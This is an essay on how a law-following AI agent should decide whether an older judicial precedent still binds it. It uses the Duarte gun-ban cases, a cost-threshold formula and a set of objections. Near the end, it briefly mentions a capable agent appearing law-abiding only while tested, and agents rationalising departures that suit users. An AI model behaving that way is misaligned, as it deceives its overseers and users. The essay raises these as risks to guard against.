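Suppose an AI agent had been running the Federal Trade Commission's payroll in March 2025, when the president removed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, and had been ordered to take her off it. *Humphrey's Executor* directly protected FTC commissioners, so an agent that followed the courts' reading would have refused, while one that followed the president's would have complied. Refusing would have been correct under the law that bound the lower courts, but it would also have let software delay a decision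 that the Supreme Court eventually ruled the president had the power to make.

O'Keefe and colleagues list ten research questions, but none is about when an older official reading stops binding an agent. The four rules, the threshold and the worked example below are this report's own analysis, based on the courts' tests.

### Four rules for an older reading

Whichever rule an agent uses, it should check two things before comparing the older reading with the later decision. The first is whether the older reading is the Supreme Court's own and directly controls the question. If so, the direct-application rule requires every lower court to keep following it, and an agent has no better claim to depart from it than those courts do. The second is whether the later court said what happens to older decisions, as the Supreme Court did in *Loper Bright* for rulings that had upheld agency actions.

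The strictest rule is to wait for express overruling. The agent searches for later decisions that name the older one, checks whether a court in any of them declared it no longer law, and confirms that the court has authority where the user lives. This should be the easiest of the four rules for language models, though they have missed some announced overrulings. An agent using this rule would have followed *Babcock v. Tyler*, on social workers' immunity, until the en banc Ninth Circuit overruled it in 2003.

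Under a "clearly on point" rule, taken from the Eleventh Circuit, the agent also treats a later decision that never mentions the older one as overruling it, but only if the two answer the same legal question differently. It has to state each holding precisely and compare only the holdings, not the reasoning. *Babcock* would have remained binding under this rule too, because the Supreme Court had never decided whether social workers have absolute immunity.

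A "clearly irreconcilable" rule takes much more work to apply. The agent lists the reasons for the older decision, identifies the method that the higher court now requires, and looks for a way to apply the older decision consistent with that method. It departs from the older decision only if it finds none. In the Ninth Circuit's view, *Babcock* cannot be applied consistently with the required method.

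Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes argument graphs, which set out a legal argument as linked steps so that a reader can check each one. An agent might use a graph to mark the steps in the older decision that the later court rejected, and a person could then see whether the conclusion still had any support. But according to Lawfare, judges often deliberately omit parts of their reasoning from their opinions, so the agent could compare only the published reasons.

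A "casts doubt" rule, from the Second and Eighth Circuits, is the easiest to trigger, since the agent needs to find only that the later decision weakens the older one's reasoning. But once the agent has dropped the precedent, it must work out what the law is without it, which a court would do with briefs from both sides.

These tests divide power among judges and give none to AI agents. An agent is most like a trial judge, who must obey circuit precedent and cannot change it, or perhaps a lawyer, who has no power over the law. Dickman would require trial judges to follow undermined precedents, and by that reasoning an agent should follow them at least as strictly. But a law-following agent is supposed to follow the law as it is. Under *Miller*, a clearly irreconcilable precedent loses its force before anyone says so, so an agent in the Ninth Circuit that waits to be told will sometimes follow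 a rule that is no longer law.

### How sure the agent should be

An agent will rarely know whether a reading is still in force, so it has to weigh two mistakes. Let p be the probability that later decisions have displaced the reading. Let c1 be the loss from dropping a reading that is still valid, and c2 the loss from keeping one that has been displaced. Correct choices have zero loss.

If the agent drops the reading, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. If it keeps the reading, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × c2. Dropping is cheaper only if

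(1 − p) × c1 < p × c2.

Adding p × c1 to both sides gives c1 < p × (c1 + c2), so the agent should depart only if

p > c1 / (c1 + c2).

Suppose, using an invented ratio, that wrongly departing from the old reading is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it. The agent then keeps the old reading unless it is more than 90% sure that the reading is no longer valid. This threshold falls to 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and to 10% if wrongly keeping the reading is nine times as bad as wrongly departing from it. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms.

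One can also use the formula to infer from a threshold how an agent weighs the two errors. If "casts doubt" meant a one-in-five chance that a precedent was dead, an agent using that rule would be treating it as four times as bad to follow a dead reading as to depart from a live one. Eighth Circuit judges need not believe this, because their full court can correct a panel that goes too far. That makes a wrong departure less harmful for them than it would be for an agent that nobody corrects.

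For an agent that follows current law, p should be the chance that a court applying its own test would refuse to follow the reading now, not the chance that the reading will eventually be abandoned. By 2010, a well-informed agent might have thought it very likely that the Ninth Circuit would eventually abandon its higher standard of proof at sentencing. The circuit did so, but panels had to apply the standard until 2024.

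The agent's estimate of p may also be wrong, and when the threshold is high, overestimating p does more harm than underestimating it. Using the same invented figures, suppose the agent puts p at 95% when the evidence supports only 60%. It drops the reading at an expected loss of 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, when keeping it would have meant a loss of 0.6. If it instead puts p at 80% when the evidence supports 95%, it keeps the reading at an expected loss of 0.95, when dropping it would have meant 0.45. The French study of implicit citations gives reason not to take an agent's own estimate at face value.

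Someone must also decide how bad each kind of mistake is for the formula, which lets private values back in. O'Keefe and colleagues favour law over company values because legislatures and courts have more legitimacy than developers do. A developer that decides how bad it is to disregard a valid gun law, compared with denying someone a constitutional right, is making the kind of judgement they wanted to take away from developers. The developer could adopt the strictness of the local courts' test, but as the Eighth Circuit example suggests, that strictness reflects the courts' own means of correcting mistakes.

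### A felon's question on four dates

Suppose a man in Los Angeles with the same nonviolent record as Steven Duarte asks an agent whether the federal ban on felons possessing guns can lawfully apply to him. The agent would also have to check state law, which this example leaves out. The Ninth Circuit's position changed several times between 2022 and 2025, so the agent's answer depends on the date and the rule it follows. In the table, "yes" means that this ban does not stop him from owning a gun.

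| Rule | 2023 | June 2024 | August 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for express overruling | No | Yes, if a panel's statement counts | No | No |
| Clearly on point | No | Yes | No | No |
| Clearly irreconcilable | Unclear: judges later split | Yes | Probably no | No |
| Casts doubt | Open | Yes, then open after *Rahimi* | Open | No |

In 2023 the older reading was *Vongxay*, which upheld the ban. The Supreme Court's decision in *Bruen* had since replaced the method for deciding gun cases. No court had overruled *Vongxay*, and *Bruen* was about licences to carry handguns, so under the two strictest rules the answer is plainly no. Under the clearly irreconcilable rule, the agent would have had to choose between the arguments that Judges Bea and Smith made a year later. Under the casts-doubt rule, *Vongxay* no longer binds, but the answer isn't automatically yes, because the agent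 would still have to decide for itself whether history supports disarming a man with this record.

The same point applies to the agent's threshold. If the agent thought there was a 50% chance that *Vongxay* was no longer binding, and a 60% chance that the ban would fail without it, the chance that the man could lawfully own a gun would be only 30%. (These figures are invented too.) The agent should compare the 30% with its threshold, rather than the 50%, because what matters to the man is whether he would be breaking the law, and the precedent's status is only part of that question.

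By June 2024 the panel had ruled that *Vongxay* no longer bound it and that the ban was unconstitutional as applied to Duarte. Read literally, the wait rule would still require the agent to follow *Vongxay*, because express overruling must come from a higher court, and one panel is not a higher court than another. But the new opinion bound every trial judge in the circuit, so the agent would have been refusing to follow the law that a court in Los Angeles had to apply. A sensible version of the rule should let the agent stop following a precedent when any court whose opinions bind the local trial courts says it is no longer binding.

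The Supreme Court decided *Rahimi* late that month, and the agent then had to ask whether that decision had in turn undermined the panel's opinion. The Court had eased the historical test but had not decided a felon's case, so the stricter rules leave the panel's opinion in place, while the casts-doubt rule probably does not. An agent using the casts-doubt rule would have dropped two circuit readings in two years and had to rely on its own view of eighteenth-century history.

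In July the circuit vacated the panel's opinion, so by August *Vongxay* governed again. Bea's arguments were still available, but *Rahimi* had strengthened Smith's side, and an agent using the clearly irreconcilable rule should probably have kept following *Vongxay*. In May 2025 the en banc court upheld the ban for all felons. In June no later decision had disturbed that ruling, so an agent would reach the same answer under every rule.

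A man wrongly told in June 2024 that he could not have a gun went without a right that the circuit recognised for only 69 days, while the panel's opinion lasted. A man who was told he could have one and bought it had a serious problem from 17 July, when possessing it was again a crime under the circuit's precedent. Duarte's sentence for that crime was 51 months. Unless the agent went back and told him, the man might not have known that the law had changed. If he was dangerous, other people were also at risk. Because of these harms, a threshold nearer 90% than 50% seems right for this question.

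The same caution harms people elsewhere. In 2024 the Third Circuit ruled for a man whose offence was lying to obtain food stamps. Until then, an agent in Philadelphia that was waiting for such a ruling would have told him that the ban applied. The delay would have harmed him, and nobody else would have had much reason to notice.

### Objections to letting agents depart

When a court departs from a precedent, it publishes its decision, so the losing side can challenge it. An agent's departure may be one line of advice, or a purchase it has already made. The user who got the answer he wanted has no reason to complain, and anyone harmed may never learn that the agent relied on a theory about precedent. Users who are refused will often object, so the developer would hear mostly from them, and their complaints would push agents towards departing more often.

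Some participants in the Cambridge workshop argued that if the law imposes duties on agents, an agent might need procedural rights, such as a lawyer and an appeal, before a court could fairly find that it had broken them. Lawfare says this seems correct. But an appeal of that kind begins with an accusation, and no one makes one when an agent quietly departs from an older reading. Kolt and colleagues come closer to addressing this problem by suggesting that systems be required to justify high-stakes decisions and that there be a way to report cases where a system broke the law. A developer could then have lawyers review a sample of the departures. That would find repeated errors, though usually after some users had acted on them.

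The objection is weaker where the agent only advises, because lawyers also give private advice that nobody appeals, and they constantly judge whether old cases are still good law. But lawyers differ from one another, each answers personally for bad advice, and the client decides what to do with the advice. When an agent acts on its own conclusion, the client no longer makes that decision.

The workshop report also raises the problem of scale. Someone must decide whether agents read statutes by their words or by their purpose, and the agents will then apply that choice automatically in every case. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a version of this problem in which one trial judge's ruling changes the law for all law-following agents at once, amplifying that judge's mistakes and inviting pressure on the courts. They suggest sending such disputes first to three trial judges chosen at random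 from around the country. The law of precedent already provides part of a remedy, because a trial judge's ruling binds no later judge. An agent that respected the hierarchy of courts would not change its reading for everyone because of one such ruling.

The same worry applies when the error comes from the model. Suppose a model wrongly stops following a precedent in 5% of cases, and a thousand users ask about it. If the errors are independent, about 50 people get a wrong answer. If every copy reasons alike, there is a 5% chance that all thousand do. The average is the same, but shared errors can do sudden damage and remove the disagreement that helps courts notice mistakes. The Fifth Circuit's error on seamen's damages stood out because the Eleventh Circuit had ruled the other way. However, a developer that learns of a shared error can correct every copy at once.

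Identical agents that all keep following an overruled precedent also repeat the same error, so this objection does not by itself favour strict rules. Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that never contest "entrenched interpretations of law" could also create problems. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise doubt that an agent should avoid every action it thinks may be unlawful, partly because legal systems may need some disobedience to develop.

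A more practical problem is that users may have a stake in the answer. Judges rely on the opposing side to find the weaknesses in an argument, and in *Beaird* the Supreme Court appointed a lawyer to argue the other side. A felon who wants a gun can send an agent Bea's opinion without Smith's dissent, or leave out a conviction for assault. The agent could find the dissent by searching for opposing arguments, but that would not reveal the conviction. It could also ask a second model to argue against the user's position, though two copies of the same model may overlook the same things.

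A user can also gain by asking repeatedly, because language models vary their answers from one attempt to the next. If an agent wrongly departs 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong departure. A litigant usually cannot resubmit the same case until he draws a panel he likes. Strict rules are less vulnerable to repeated asking, because the agent can check a database to see whether an express overruling exists.

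The agent itself may also look for an excuse to drop a precedent. Hernandez Delgado (2025) argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that current training cannot guarantee lasting obedience to the law, and that a capable agent might appear law-abiding only while it is being tested. An agent that aims only at the letter of the law might also satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. A casts-doubt rule would give such an agent many excuses, since a clever reader can find some tension between almost any old case and a newer one. O'Keefe and colleagues see the same risk when they ask how to distinguish a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation from a rationalisation. A useful check would be whether an agent drops precedents that stand in the user's way more readily than precedents that help the user.

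### Keeping the old reading and telling someone

A judge has to rule for one side, but an agent can often avoid choosing between the readings. If one reading forbids an act and the other only permits it, not acting is lawful under both. For example, the man in Los Angeles breaks no law by not buying a gun on any of the four dates. An agent can therefore follow the old reading, say that a later decision has put it in question, and let a person decide whether to depart from it.

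The same comparison works for this third option. Let d be the loss from asking, including the delay, and suppose that the person gets the answer right. Asking has the smallest expected loss when d is less than both (1 − p) × c1 and p × c2, that is, when p is between d / c2 and 1 − d / c1. With the invented losses of 9 and 1, and a loss of 0.45 from asking, the agent should ask when p is between 45% and 95%. It should keep the old reading without asking below that range and depart without asking above it. If the loss from asking is only 0.09, the range is 9% to 99%, so the agent would hardly ever depart on its own.

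O'Keefe and colleagues say that an agent that consulted lawyers on every legal question would lose much of its efficiency, and people who get too many warnings stop reading them. The workshop discussed a related idea, "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation limits its use of AI in favour of human judgement, for example when the system is uncertain. Proponents of this idea should watch how the system learns to be uncertain. Lawfare gives the example of a model that has learned that men commit more violent crime and so refuses a man a request that it would grant a woman. An agent that referred men's gun questions to a lawyer more often than women's would raise the same problem.

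Courts offer a model for combining the rules. A D.C. Circuit panel that doubts a precedent can consult its colleagues before dropping it, and a Sixth Circuit panel criticised the *Lemon* test while still applying it. An agent could use the loose casts-doubt test to decide when to raise a conflict, and depart from the older reading on its own only after an express overruling or a decision clearly on point. In 2023, it would have told the man that the ban applied to him under *Vongxay*, that *Bruen* had put that decision in question, and that he should not rely on that argument to buy a gun. In June 2024, it would have told him that a new ruling favoured people with his record but that the circuit could still set it aside.

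Asking a person does not always solve the problem. An agent that calculates a sentencing range must either apply a disputed commentary note or ignore it. Either choice disadvantages one side, so the old reading is no safer than the new one. The person who answers may also have a stake in the outcome. An AI agent working for the government should ask someone other than the official who gave the order. When a private user has no lawyer, the agent may have only the user to ask, but the user at least learns that the point is in dispute.

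Flagging a conflict also addresses much of the worry about entrenched readings, because someone can challenge a precedent in court while obeying it. If an agent helping Duarte's trial lawyers had treated *Vongxay* as settling the question, it would have left out the Second Amendment argument, as they did. An agent that reported the existing criticism of *Vongxay* might have prompted them to raise the argument and lose, which would have met the objection of the two en banc judges who thought he had raised it too late.
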